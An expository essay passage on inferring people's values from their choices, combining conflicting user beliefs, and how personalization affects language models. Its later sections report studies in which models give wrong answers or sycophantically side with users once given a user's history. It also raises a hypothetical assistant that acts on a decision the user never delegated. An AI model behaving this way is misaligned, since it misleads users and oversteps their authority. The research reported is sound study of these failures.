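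Karni's solution is to observe a richer kind of choice, a plan that depends on information the person may receive, such as a cholesterol test result. For each possible result, the person chooses an action that affects their health, such as a diet, and a bet on their health, such as an insurance policy. Some policies would compensate the person exactly enough to make them equally well off ill or healthy. With such a policy, news about their health would not change how they compare diets. This pattern lets an observer identify those policies, and therefore the person's probabilities, from choices alone. The method assumes that news changes people's beliefs but not their tastes. It also needs detailed plans from everyone, which no chatbot company collects. In *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli (2019) argues against the common view among decision theorists that the problem is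 solvable only when people can influence which state occurs, as dieters can.

### Any behaviour fits any reward

Everything so far has assumed that people maximize expected utility. But people forget things, plan badly and give in to temptation, so a system that learns from their behaviour has to infer how they make decisions as well as what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't determine both.

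They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a "planner" p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed behaviour π if p(R) = π. To make the problem as easy as possible, they assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same behaviour.

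Patient A's choice of the treatment is therefore compatible with all of these accounts:

| What the person wants | How the person decides |
|---|---|
| Full health | Sensibly |
| Nothing at all | By a fixed habit that has no aim |
| To do exactly what they in fact do | Perfectly |
| Disability | By always picking the option that serves this goal worst |

Observing A in more situations wouldn't help, since each account can cover every situation.

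When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. In any compatible pair, applying the planner to the reward reproduces the person's behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The absurd accounts in the second and third rows are close to this minimum, because a program can produce them from a description of the behaviour and a few extra lines of code.

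A sensible account probably needs more, because it has to specify how strong each bias is, and that strength can vary between situations. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture. Even if they are wrong about it, the fourth row is still a problem. Reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back is enough to turn the sensible account into its opposite. The two accounts are therefore almost equally simple, so we can't choose between them by preferring the simpler one, even if we count a program's running time as well as its length.

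### What ordinary assumptions can settle

Nobody seriously believes that A is trying, and failing, to become disabled. Armstrong and Mindermann agree, and note that people infer one another's wishes fairly consistently, which they take as evidence that people share assumptions they didn't get from observation. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what people are likely to want and what counts as deciding well. The theorem therefore shows that a system needs some normative assumptions, but not that they have to be controversial.

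The logit choice model assumes that people are at least slightly more likely to choose the option they value more. This assumption excludes the account in which A wants disability, but it works badly for systematic mistakes. If someone who wants to quit smoking buys cigarettes every day, a model that allows only for random error will assign a higher value to smoking than to quitting.

Developers could add assumptions about particular biases, but people disagree about which choices are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky of the Allais paradox, a pair of choices in which many people violate expected utility theory. Participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A developer who corrects for a bias takes a side in such disagreements for every user.

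Ordinary assumptions also leave cases like patient C's unresolved, because C reasons correctly from a false belief. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which the same ambiguity reverses a person's apparent goal. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice stays in the hand. She may want the money and think she will probably win, because the odds favour her. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and think he probably will, because he seems so confident. Either way she is acting sensibly on what she believes, although the two goals are opposites.

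Looking inside Alice's head could show whether she was estimating the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner, if we knew how to interpret what we found. A more practical approach, which Armstrong and Mindermann mention in a footnote, is to watch what she does when she knows Bob's hand. She will then fold against the two tens if she wants the money, and stay in if she wants Bob to win. This still relies on ordinary assumptions about people, but nearly everyone would accept them.

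### Choices between partial trajectories

Beliefs affect choices largely because people have to guess what will happen next. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, use this to separate beliefs from goals. They consider a person who watches pairs of short clips of a robot or a game and says which they prefer. The standard model assumes that people add up the rewards they see in each clip. But a chess player who only wants to win will prefer a clip that ends with capturing the opponent's queen, because they expect it to lead to a win. Someone using the standard model would wrongly conclude that the player values capturing queens for its own sake.

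Marklund and Van Roy instead score each clip by its "bootstrapped return":

score = r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_T−1, a_T−1) + V(s_T)

Here r is the reward for each step of the clip, and V is how well the person expects things to go from the clip's final state, s_T. The scores are then used in the logit choice model. The reward r represents the person's goals, while V depends on their beliefs about the future, which can be wrong.

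We can separate the two because V depends only on where a clip ends. If two clips end in the same state, V cancels out, and the person's choice depends only on the rewards along the way. Marklund and Van Roy prove a more general result. They assume that some reward function expresses the person's preferences over complete futures, that the person compares clips by imagining how each would continue, and that the imagined continuation settles into the same long-run pattern from any starting point. Under these assumptions, if r and V fit all of the person's choices between clips, then r correctly expresses the person's goals, whatever they believe about the environment.

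In a test of the method, two simulated people both want a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One has correct beliefs. The other thinks the robot can leave the grid on one side and reappear on the opposite side, and so considers every corner close to the goal. The two make different choices, but the method recovers the same reward function from both.

The model needed about 15,000 comparisons from each simulated person to get the typical error down to 0.1, on a scale where rewards run from 0 to 1, even though it had only 50 numbers to learn, a reward and a value of V for each of the 25 squares. Marklund and Van Roy had deliberately made this test difficult by leaving out pairs of clips that ended on the same square. Learning was faster with only such pairs, especially when the person's expectations about the future had a large effect on their choices.

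The method also requires clips that include some of the outcomes people care about. Medical advice has almost all of its effects after the answer ends. If every answer leads to its own ending, r and V always appear as a sum, and no number of comparisons can separate them. With B and C, a doctor could avoid this problem by describing complete outcomes instead of options. Like A and B, C would rank recovery after the treatment above partial relief from the drug, and both above disability. The doctor would still need gambles with stated odds to find out how much better C considers each outcome than the next.

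### What raters believe about the system

Raters also have beliefs about the AI system they are judging. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. A rater who trusts the car's steering may prefer a clip of the cliff road, and one who doesn't may prefer the inland road, even if they agree on how much speed and safety matter.

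In their preference model, raters judge each action by how well things would go if the system then continued as they expect it to. Dandekar and colleagues compare a rater's beliefs with the ideal ones, meaning those that would lead to the best possible system after training. If the rater is wrong by δ about the value of one action, the trained system loses at most

δ / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor, which measures how much future rewards count. With γ = 0.9, an error of 0.5 could cost up to 5. The proof covers a simple case in which raters compare single steps and never choose at random.

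In another experiment, a simulated robot has to cross a seven-by-seven grid without falling off a cliff. The robot sometimes moves at random, and the simulated rater makes an assumption about how often. The table shows the robot's average score after training on the rater's choices.

| Rater assumes random moves | Robot never moves at random | 10% of the time | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
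| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

In three of the four columns, the robot did best when the rater's beliefs about it were correct. The exception was the robot that moved at random 10% of the time, which did better when the rater believed it was perfect. A rater who expected perfect control from the clumsier robots approved of routes close to the cliff, and the robots often fell.

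Dandekar and colleagues tested whether real people's beliefs have this effect in a study with simulated driving videos. One group first saw the car drive well, another saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one, all of them legal. Attention checks and balancing the groups left 138 of the 259 participants. People who had seen the crash chose the cautious drives more often than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group.

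A user component fitted to these choices would probably represent the people who saw the crash as more cautious by nature, even though the videos were assigned at random. Participants' written comments suggest that the crash lowered their opinion of the car's abilities, which is a change in belief, but seeing it may also have temporarily changed their values by making them care more about safety. The analysis also included only answers that people said they were extremely confident in.

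Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about the system's known limitations, or showing them how it currently behaves before they judge it. They add that the examples must be representative, because a developer could steer the ratings by choosing flattering ones.

### Ratings without a stable preference behind them

All of these methods assume that a person has values for the data to reveal. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings don't reflect any stable preference. They draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study by Philip Converse in which people asked the same political question months apart often gave unrelated answers. They divide ratings into four categories:

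- Non-attitudes, where the person has no preference and answers because the task requires it.
- Constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever happens to be salient.
- Measurement artifacts, such as a rating from somebody who misread the task.
- Genuine preferences, which stay much the same over time and across different wordings.

Researchers found 683 cases in PRISM, a dataset of rated chatbot conversations, in which the same person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In about 20% of them, the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. Of the 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt, answer and model were exactly the same, the researchers judged 57% to be non-attitudes, 32% constructed preferences, 9% measurement artifacts and 2% (a single case) a genuine but unsettled preference. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different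 occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, an answer that could be seen as either balanced or evasive.

These percentages cover only ratings already found to be inconsistent, so they don't show that 57% of all ratings are empty. The categories also depend partly on which subjects the researchers thought people could have preferences about.

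Wording also affected people's ratings. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts with the same meaning. About 17% of the time, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rephrased version. But 71% of the time the two ratings were within 15 points, so most people were responding mainly to the meaning.

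When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. They conclude that inconsistency biases the results toward permissiveness. Another possible explanation is that someone who rates nearly everything as very harmful will look consistent however little thought they give it, so removing inconsistent raters might favour strict people over careful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this kind of filtering produces better reward models.

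Disagreement between people seems to have more sensible causes. In *Diverging Preferences* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined two datasets in which several people had compared the same answers, and found that preferences diverged in 39% of cases in one and 24% in the other. They looked for causes in samples of these cases and often found more than one. Answer length played a part in 38% of the disagreements in the first dataset and 44% in the second, and an ambiguous request in 20% and 22%. This is compatible with the findings of Ghafouri and colleagues, since a person can have a real preference for short answers but no settled opinion about a greeting.

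Zhang and colleagues also found that factual or other errors in the answers contributed to 14% of the disagreements in one dataset and 24% in the other. They note that errors can be hard to spot and that people may differ about how much errors matter. A rater who overlooks a false statement makes the same choice as one who notices it and doesn't mind, just as C makes the same choice as B.

Consistency checks can't solve this problem. C would choose the drug today, next month and under any wording, as long as C believed the treatment works half the time. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, which is that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every consistency test even if the developers meant something else.

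### Asking people what they believe, or telling them the facts

The most direct way to tell B and C apart is to ask them how often they think the treatment works. B would say seven times in ten and C five times in ten. A system could then interpret each patient's choice using the patient's own probability instead of the true one. It would infer that B rates partial relief above 0.7 and that C rates it above 0.5, which is correct for both. To give advice, it could combine each patient's values with the true success rate. It would need to ask C more questions first, because a rating above 0.5 could support either recommendation.

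Telling both patients the true rate would supply the missing information. C would switch to the treatment, which puts C's rating of partial relief between 0.5 and 0.7, and B would keep the drug. The same experiment would work with chatbot ratings. Researchers could have people choose between answers, give a random half the relevant facts, and then have everyone choose again. The uninformed half is necessary because some people will change their answers without learning anything, as happened with the repeated ratings in PRISM. If informed people switched much more often than the others, many of the original choices must have depended on beliefs. If they switched no more often, the choices would be better evidence of values, provided people had understood and believed the information.

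Both methods rely on assumptions. People may state a probability they made up on the spot, and a vivid presentation of the facts can affect what they care about as well as what they believe. C might also doubt the official figure, or accept it in general but think it doesn't apply to C. Researchers can check for this by asking people for their probabilities again after informing them.

Developers can improve the data they collect before such experiments are done. A chatbot could tell each patient that the treatment works seven times in ten before asking which option they prefer. If the patients accepted the figure, differences between their choices would come mostly from their values, and the user component would reflect their beliefs much less. This is harder when informed people disagree about the figure.

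## Can people with different beliefs share one world model?

Suppose a system has learned what each of its users believes and values. It could combine the beliefs into one set of probabilities and the values into one utility function, then choose the option with the highest expected utility. This works well when users agree on the probabilities. In 1955, John Harsanyi proved that if everyone maximizes expected utility with the same probabilities, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, then the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. Researchers who want AI systems to follow everybody's combined preferences usually appeal to this theorem, according to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). However, the theorem doesn't cover users who disagree about the facts.

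### Hylland and Zeckhauser's theorem

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, considered groups that maximize expected utility and asked whether they could meet three conditions:

- The group's probabilities depend only on its members' probabilities, and its utilities only on their utilities.
- If all members give an event the same probability, so does the group.
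- The group never chooses an option if everyone prefers another one that is available (the Pareto principle).

They proved that only a dictatorial rule for beliefs meets all three, meaning that the group has to adopt one particular member's probabilities, whatever the others believe.

A bet that matters almost entirely to one person shows why the conditions conflict. Suppose one member gives an event a probability of 0.9, another gives it 0.1, and the group uses the average, 0.5. The first member gains 1 if the event happens and loses 5 if it doesn't. That member expects to gain 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4, but the group's probability gives the same member an expected loss of 2, since 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 5 = −2. If the second member also gets a tiny benefit from the bet, both members want the bet but the group refuses it.

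With suitable stakes, the same problem arises for any group probability other than 0.9. A similar bet on behalf of the second member would require the group to use 0.1, but the first condition prevents the group from switching between the two figures depending on whose interests are at stake. The group can only adopt one member's probability, and it must then ignore the other member's values too, or the second bet would still create a problem. Mongin, in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, finds that a stricter form of the Pareto principle, which also applies when some members are indifferent, leaves no possible rule unless the members' probabilities or utilities are identical.

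### A duel that both people want

In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) argue against the third condition, although it seems hard to reject. In their example, two men agree to fight a duel. Each man values winning at 1, losing (and dying) at −5, and not fighting at 0. If each thinks he has a 0.9 chance of winning, each expects 0.4 from the duel, so both want to fight.

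The two men can't both be right that the duel is worthwhile. If p is the probability that the first man wins, the duel is worth 6p − 5 to him and 1 − 6p to his opponent. These add up to −4 for every value of p (assuming we can compare the two men's utilities). Each man needs a better than 5/6 chance of winning for the duel to be worthwhile, and no single belief about who will win gives both of them that chance.

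Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity" because people share a preference but not the reasons for it. In another of Mongin's examples, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some want the old way of life to end and expect the bridge to end it. Others want to keep that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little more convenience. Mongin argues that an international organization shouldn't treat their agreement as a reason to fund the bridge, since the two groups have opposite reasons for wanting it. This doesn't show that the bridge is a bad idea. Similarly, Gilboa and colleagues claim only that society can't use the men's agreement to justify the duel.

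### Respecting only some agreements

Gilboa and colleagues therefore weaken the third condition. Their group has to share its members' indifference between two options only if the members agree on how likely each option's outcomes are. They prove that the group's utilities must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, and its probabilities a weighted average of theirs. In the duel, a group that weights both men equally assigns each a 0.5 chance of winning and decides against fighting. The drawback is that the group sometimes overrules a preference that all its members share. The weakened condition also allows a dictator, since all the weight could go to one person, though further conditions can prevent this.

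Even agreement about a probability can be misleading. Mongin describes an urn with a few white balls, say one in ten. Two people each draw a ball and put it back, without seeing the other's. An observer then asks each of them how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn was even, meaning zero or two. Both say 10%, so averaging their answers also gives 10%. But only someone who had drawn a white ball would give that answer, so both balls must have been white and the number was certainly even.

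Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, proposes the linear-geometric rule, which still adds up utilities but multiplies probabilities:

group probability of state s ∝ p₁(s)^w₁ × … × p_n(s)^w_n

Here the weights w add up to 1, and the group rescales the results so that its probabilities also add up to 1. Suppose the states in the urn example are the four possible pairs of draws. Each person has ruled out every pair in which their own ball was black, so the product is zero for every pair except two white balls. The group correctly concludes that the number was even. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) makes the same point with an example about a horse race.

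Dietrich's main argument for multiplying is about new information. In a variant of the duel, the first man wins if he is stronger, and the second man wins if he is stronger or has a better weapon. The first man gives these three states probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, and the second man gives them 0.15, 0.15 and 0.70. Both then learn that the second man does not have a better weapon. The table shows the group's new probability that the first man will win, with both men's probabilities weighted equally.

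| Rule for beliefs | Combine beliefs, then update | Update beliefs, then combine |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.833 | 0.722 |
| Multiplying | 0.805 | 0.805 |

With the utilities in this variant, the group should favour the duel only if this probability is above 0.8. A group that averages would therefore decide differently depending on whether it combined the men's beliefs before or after the news. *Groupthink* (Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak, 2014) extends to groups the standard argument that an individual who doesn't update by the rules of probability will accept a series of bets that is sure to lose money. Dietrich proves that if there are at least three states, and small changes in members' preferences never make the group's preferences jump, only linear-geometric rules both update correctly and meet a minimal form of the Pareto principle.

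That minimal form is weaker than Gilboa and colleagues' condition, because the group has to respect shared indifference only when its members agree on every probability, including those with no bearing on the choice. The result of multiplying also depends on how we divide up the states. If the only states in the urn example were "even" and "odd", multiplying would give 10%, just as averaging does. Multiplying also lets anyone whose beliefs have positive weight veto a possibility by giving it a probability of zero.

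People who each consider a range of probabilities plausible may not need to agree exactly. A group can follow the Pareto principle and give weight to everyone's values as long as the ranges overlap. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, attribute this result to earlier work but show that spurious unanimity can arise even when the ranges are identical. In their example, a reform would bring Ann 30 in one state and −70 in another, and Bob the reverse. Both think the first state's probability is between 0.2 and 0.8. Neither can conclude that the status quo is at least as good for them, because each would expect to gain at some plausible probability. A group that shared their hesitation could not reject the reform, even though its total expected value is −40 at every probability.

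### An assistant that decides for a group

The economists were writing about societies and committees, so applying their results to AI is an inference. An assistant that manages a family's savings with one set of probabilities for everybody is in the same position as the group in the theorem. If family members disagree about facts, the assistant must either always side with one of them or sometimes refuse what they all want.

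The assistant could take its probabilities from evidence instead of from its users' opinions. Mongin describes a similar approach in the "ex post" school of economists, who derive the group's utilities from its members but let the observer supply the probabilities. Mongin complains that they don't explain where the observer's probabilities should come from. For an AI system, the natural source would be the shared component. But this wouldn't remove the conflict, because the one-person bet produces it whenever the assistant's probability differs from that person's own.

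Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, discuss shared AI systems directly and choose the opposite solution, keeping the Pareto principle and giving up the single world model. In their example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever is right about the color, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, which is more than the 20 from sharing it.

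Critch and Russell prove that if a plan can't be changed to make one person better off without making another worse off, it must judge each person's interests by that person's own beliefs and give more weight to whoever better predicts the robot's observations. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake turns out to be red. Alice's weight is multiplied by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1, the probabilities they had given to a red cake. The robot then gives Alice the whole cake, because that scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while sharing it scores 20 and giving it all to Bob scores 3.

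The cake example has the same structure as the duel. The bet yields a total of 30, whatever the colour, while sharing yields 40. Critch and Russell accept the bet because they want people, and even rival countries, to find a shared system more attractive than separate ones. They also assume that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree, which makes the bet easier to defend than one between people who don't realize they disagree.

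A group assistant should therefore tell its users when they want the same thing for conflicting reasons, and ask them to compare evidence. In the urn example, hearing each other's answers would be enough for both people to realize that both balls were white. If users still disagree, letting them bet a cake does little harm, but betting a family's savings is more like the duel. In such cases, I would favour having the assistant use probabilities based on evidence, even though it would sometimes refuse a plan that everyone liked.

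To recognize spurious unanimity, the assistant needs to know what people believe, which their choices alone may not reveal. In his paper on Bayesian experts, Mongin finds that the impossibility disappears if utilities can vary freely between states. But people's choices then no longer determine their probabilities, so the assistant cannot use those choices to infer the beliefs that a shared world model was supposed to combine.

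### An assistant that advises one person

The theorem doesn't apply to an assistant that advises one person, because the assistant has only that person's values to serve. But it still has to decide whether to use its own probabilities or the user's, a question the economists don't discuss either. Patient C from the previous section rates partial relief at 0.6 and prefers the drug only because they believe the treatment works half the time. An assistant that used the true rate, 0.7, would recommend the treatment.

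The case for using the system's probabilities is that they serve C's values better, provided that they are more accurate. People usually ask for advice to learn something they don't know. Using each user's own beliefs could also be dangerous. If each duellist consulted the assistant privately, it would tell both to fight. An assistant with a single estimate could not do that, since only one man can have a better than 5/6 chance of winning.

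An AI that adopted its users' beliefs would also be sycophantic by policy. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) models an AI that shifts its estimate of some quantity toward whatever each user is inclined to think. Users who correctly allow for the shift still move closer together after receiving advice. Suppose two users with opposite leanings are 2 points apart and each gives the advice a weight of one half. The gap shrinks to 1 point if they allow for the whole shift, but it grows to 2.5 if the AI shifts its advice to each of them by 1.5 points more than they allow for.

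One reason to use the user's probabilities is that the user may have information the system lacks. For example, C may have had a scan that makes success less likely. The system's figure could also be wrong, and an error in a shared component affects everyone who relies on it. Finally, the decision is C's to make. Under the model specification in *SIGMA* (2026), a model should make clear any risks a person may have overlooked and then respect their choice on matters that are legitimately theirs to decide.

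But the system can respect C's choice without sharing C's beliefs. It can ask why C expects the treatment to work only half the time. If the reason is a scan, the system should use the result to revise its estimate for C. If the reason is a rumour, the system should keep its estimate at 0.7 and recommend the treatment, though C can still choose the drug.

The distinction matters more when an assistant can act as well as advise. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), people were more likely to reject AI advisers altogether when the proposed tasks gave the AI more autonomy. People did not necessarily permit an adviser to act for them, even if it matched their decisions and reasons. If an assistant booked the treatment because it was confident in its own figure, it would be making a decision that C had not delegated to it.

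The system can also tell C how much the disagreement matters, without pretending to agree. Given C's values, the treatment is the better choice if it works more than 60% of the time. C can compare that threshold with the evidence for 70% and with any reasons to expect a lower figure.

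## Do language models keep facts apart from what they know about the user?

To tell patient C the true success rate and still respect C's choice, an assistant has to use what it knows about C in one part of its answer and ignore it in another. Most commercial assistants put a user profile or pieces of earlier conversations into the prompt as text along with the question, and the same network reads all of it. A note that C distrusts the treatment could therefore change the success rate the model reports. Several research groups have tested language models for this failure.

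### Wrong answers that appear only with a user's history

*When Personalization Misleads* calls this failure a "personalization-induced hallucination" and defines it as a case in which a model's most probable answer to a question is right without the user's information and wrong with it. An example is a model that tells a stranger the treatment works 70% of the time, but says 50% after reading about C's doubts. The definition excludes errors the model would make for anybody. It also excludes cases in which a user's history corrects an answer, so the number of these hallucinations doesn't measure the net effect of personalization on accuracy.

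The paper attributes the problem to entanglement, which it describes geometrically. While a network works on a question, its internal state at each layer is a long list of numbers, h. Adding the user's history changes the state to h + v. Suppose, as a simplification, that the state points toward the right answer to the extent that it lies along some direction f of length 1. The history then changes the model's grip on the fact by

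(h + v) · f − h · f = v · f = |v| × cos θ

where θ is the angle between v and f. At a right angle, cos θ is 0 and the history leaves the fact alone. If v has length 2 and points 120 degrees away from f, the state moves back by 1 along the factual direction. The paper proposes that the shifts from personalization are generally not at right angles to the factual ones.

To support this, the researchers compared the network's final-layer state when it answered with and without the user's history. The two states were less similar for hallucinated answers than for truthful ones (p < 0.001). Entanglement would explain this result, but so would other causes. A hallucinated answer uses different words from the original, and the final layer determines which words the network produces, so the two states would differ whatever had caused the error.

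The behavioural evidence is stronger. The researchers built PFQABench, a benchmark of 1,000 questions for 500 users. Half the questions can't be answered without the user's history. The other half are factual questions that require combining several facts and should have the same answer for everyone. Three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered the questions, using four common methods of supplying the history, and another language model marked the answers.

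The models answered between 8.8% and 40.4% of the factual questions correctly when the prompt included the user's history. When the researchers cancelled the history's effect on questions where it seemed harmful, accuracy usually rose to about 80%, so most of the errors came from the history rather than missing knowledge. Accuracy also fell as the prompt included more of the history. These figures don't estimate how often personalization causes errors in ordinary use, because the benchmark's factual questions are deliberately aligned with sessions in the users' histories.

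In a further experiment, small language models acted as learners. Each learner discussed 100 factual questions it couldn't answer with a larger model, the teacher, which had up to 32 billion parameters. Each discussion continued until the learner judged that it could answer. Learners whose teacher had a user's history in its prompt were less accurate afterwards than learners with an ordinary teacher, by 10.5% on average across eight pairings of learner and teacher. A learner with one billion parameters may accept claims that a person would question, so the experiment shows how an error could spread but doesn't measure how many people would believe it.

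### A repair that mostly switches personalization off

The same paper proposes a repair, Factuality-Preserving Personalized Steering, which works on the network's internal state while it answers. It has three steps:

1. Find the layer where the user's history most changes the probability of the correct answer. The researchers measure this at every layer, on examples where the history spoils a factual answer and examples where it makes a personal answer possible.
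2. At that layer, train a simple classifier to tell these two kinds of example apart. For a new question, it gives a probability that the history is doing harm.
3. Adjust the internal state according to that probability.

The last step has three versions. The hard version subtracts the whole shift v when the probability passes a threshold, which returns the state to what it would have been without the history. The soft version keeps the shift but pushes the state along a fixed direction that runs from the average state for personal questions to the average state for factual ones, or the opposite way if the history seems useful. The mixed version uses soft steering below the threshold and hard removal above it.

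The table shows the percentage of questions that Llama 3.1 8B got right with two of the four methods of supplying the history.

| Repair | Factual, history as a profile | Personal, history as a profile | Factual, retrieved history | Personal, retrieved history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2 | 47.2 | 8.8 | 35.6 |
| Hard | 80.8 | 37.6 | 80.8 | 25.6 |
| Soft | 20.8 | 48.4 | 31.2 | 36.0 |
| Mixed | 75.2 | 46.4 | 80.4 | 34.8 |

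Across all twelve combinations of model and method, the mixed version raised factual accuracy to between 58.0% and 85.2% and lowered scores on personal questions by at most 3.6 points. It also recovered part of the simulated learners' losses, an average improvement of 7.0%.

These are large gains, but they come mainly from ignoring the user when the question is factual. Soft steering is the only version that tries to correct the facts while leaving the user's information in place, and it achieved much less. The repair is therefore good evidence that a network's internal state can be used to detect when a user's history may distort factual answers, but little evidence that the distortion can be removed without losing the rest of the user's information.

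The classifier could also succeed just by recognizing the type of question, because all its examples of harm are factual questions and all its examples of benefit are personal ones. Patient C's question about whether to have the treatment is both factual and personal. The answer depends on the true success rate and on C's rating of partial relief, so a system that removed everything it knew about C could get the success rate right but couldn't take C's rating into account.

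### Do models take the user's side?

A model can also go along with a user without getting a checkable fact wrong, for instance when the user asks whether they behaved badly. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied this with real conversation histories. Over two weeks, 38 students at US colleges each asked a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini an average of 90 everyday questions. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers decide who was in the wrong. In all ten, the readers had decided against the person asking. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done something wrong. GPT-4o judged the answers and agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 81.5% of a sample.

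The table shows how often each model was sycophantic without context, and the estimated change in percentage points when it had either the student's conversations or a short memory profile drawn from them.

| Model | No context | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
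| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

GPT 5.1 didn't become significantly more sycophantic when given either kind of information, and Llama 4 Scout didn't when given a profile. This consistency doesn't mean the advice was good, since GPT 5.1 took the user's side in 41% of answers whoever was asking.

A profile contains less information than the conversations it summarizes, yet for three models it had a much larger effect. Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction to personalize, which came with the profile, may matter more than what the model learned about the user. Some models also became more sycophantic after long conversations that had nothing to do with the user, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Part of the effect of a user's history may therefore come from having a long prompt. (Llama's results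 are the least secure, because the researchers had to discard the 38% of student conversations that made it produce gibberish.)

Jain and colleagues also asked two of the models to explain one policy the government could adopt on each of ten political topics, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. Access to the conversations made no significant difference overall. It improved the match, by roughly 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale, only when the model could correctly infer the student's politics. That improvement isn't clearly a failure to keep facts apart from what the model knows about the user, because the model was free to choose the policy and could pick one the student would like while still describing it accurately.

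### Agreement that is and isn't appropriate

Agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user is wrong or has no good grounds for the claim. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) therefore count only "inappropriate agreement", where a model endorses a claim it should have corrected or qualified. They wrote 3,298 messages in the voices of invented people, each containing a claim whose validity they had labelled in advance. The claims concern facts, morals, the users' opinions of themselves, their work, and the nature of AI. An automated grader compared each model's reply with the label, and its judgments matched those of the majority of human judges on 92% of 299 test cases.

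They gave these messages to 14 models, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the person supposedly writing. Adding the profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. The rate rose for every model, but by only 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus, compared with 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so profile-like text alone doesn't cause the increase. The increase seems to depend on the match between the person and the claim. It was nearly the same for high-stakes and medium-stakes claims, so the models weren't more careful when a mistake would be more serious.

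The profile also had less effect when it was further from the message. With about 32,000 tokens of scientific and technical questions between them, the increase in inappropriate agreement over no personalization shrank to 2.42 points. The questions on their own reduced inappropriate agreement by 1.45 points, whereas Jain and colleagues found a different result for Llama and Gemini with other long conversations. A developer could use this by keeping the profile far from factual questions in the prompt, but that would presumably weaken its influence on advice too.

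The paper also examines whether the tendency originates in training. Many researchers suspect that people reward flattery when they compare answers. In three public datasets, the more agreeable answer was chosen more often than the less agreeable one, but by margins of only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and much of this preference concerned claims that were true. When a user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, the preference depended on the dataset. Voters on the website Chatbot Arena preferred the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while annotators for Community Alignment, a dataset collected in five countries to study differences in values, slightly preferred the less agreeable one.

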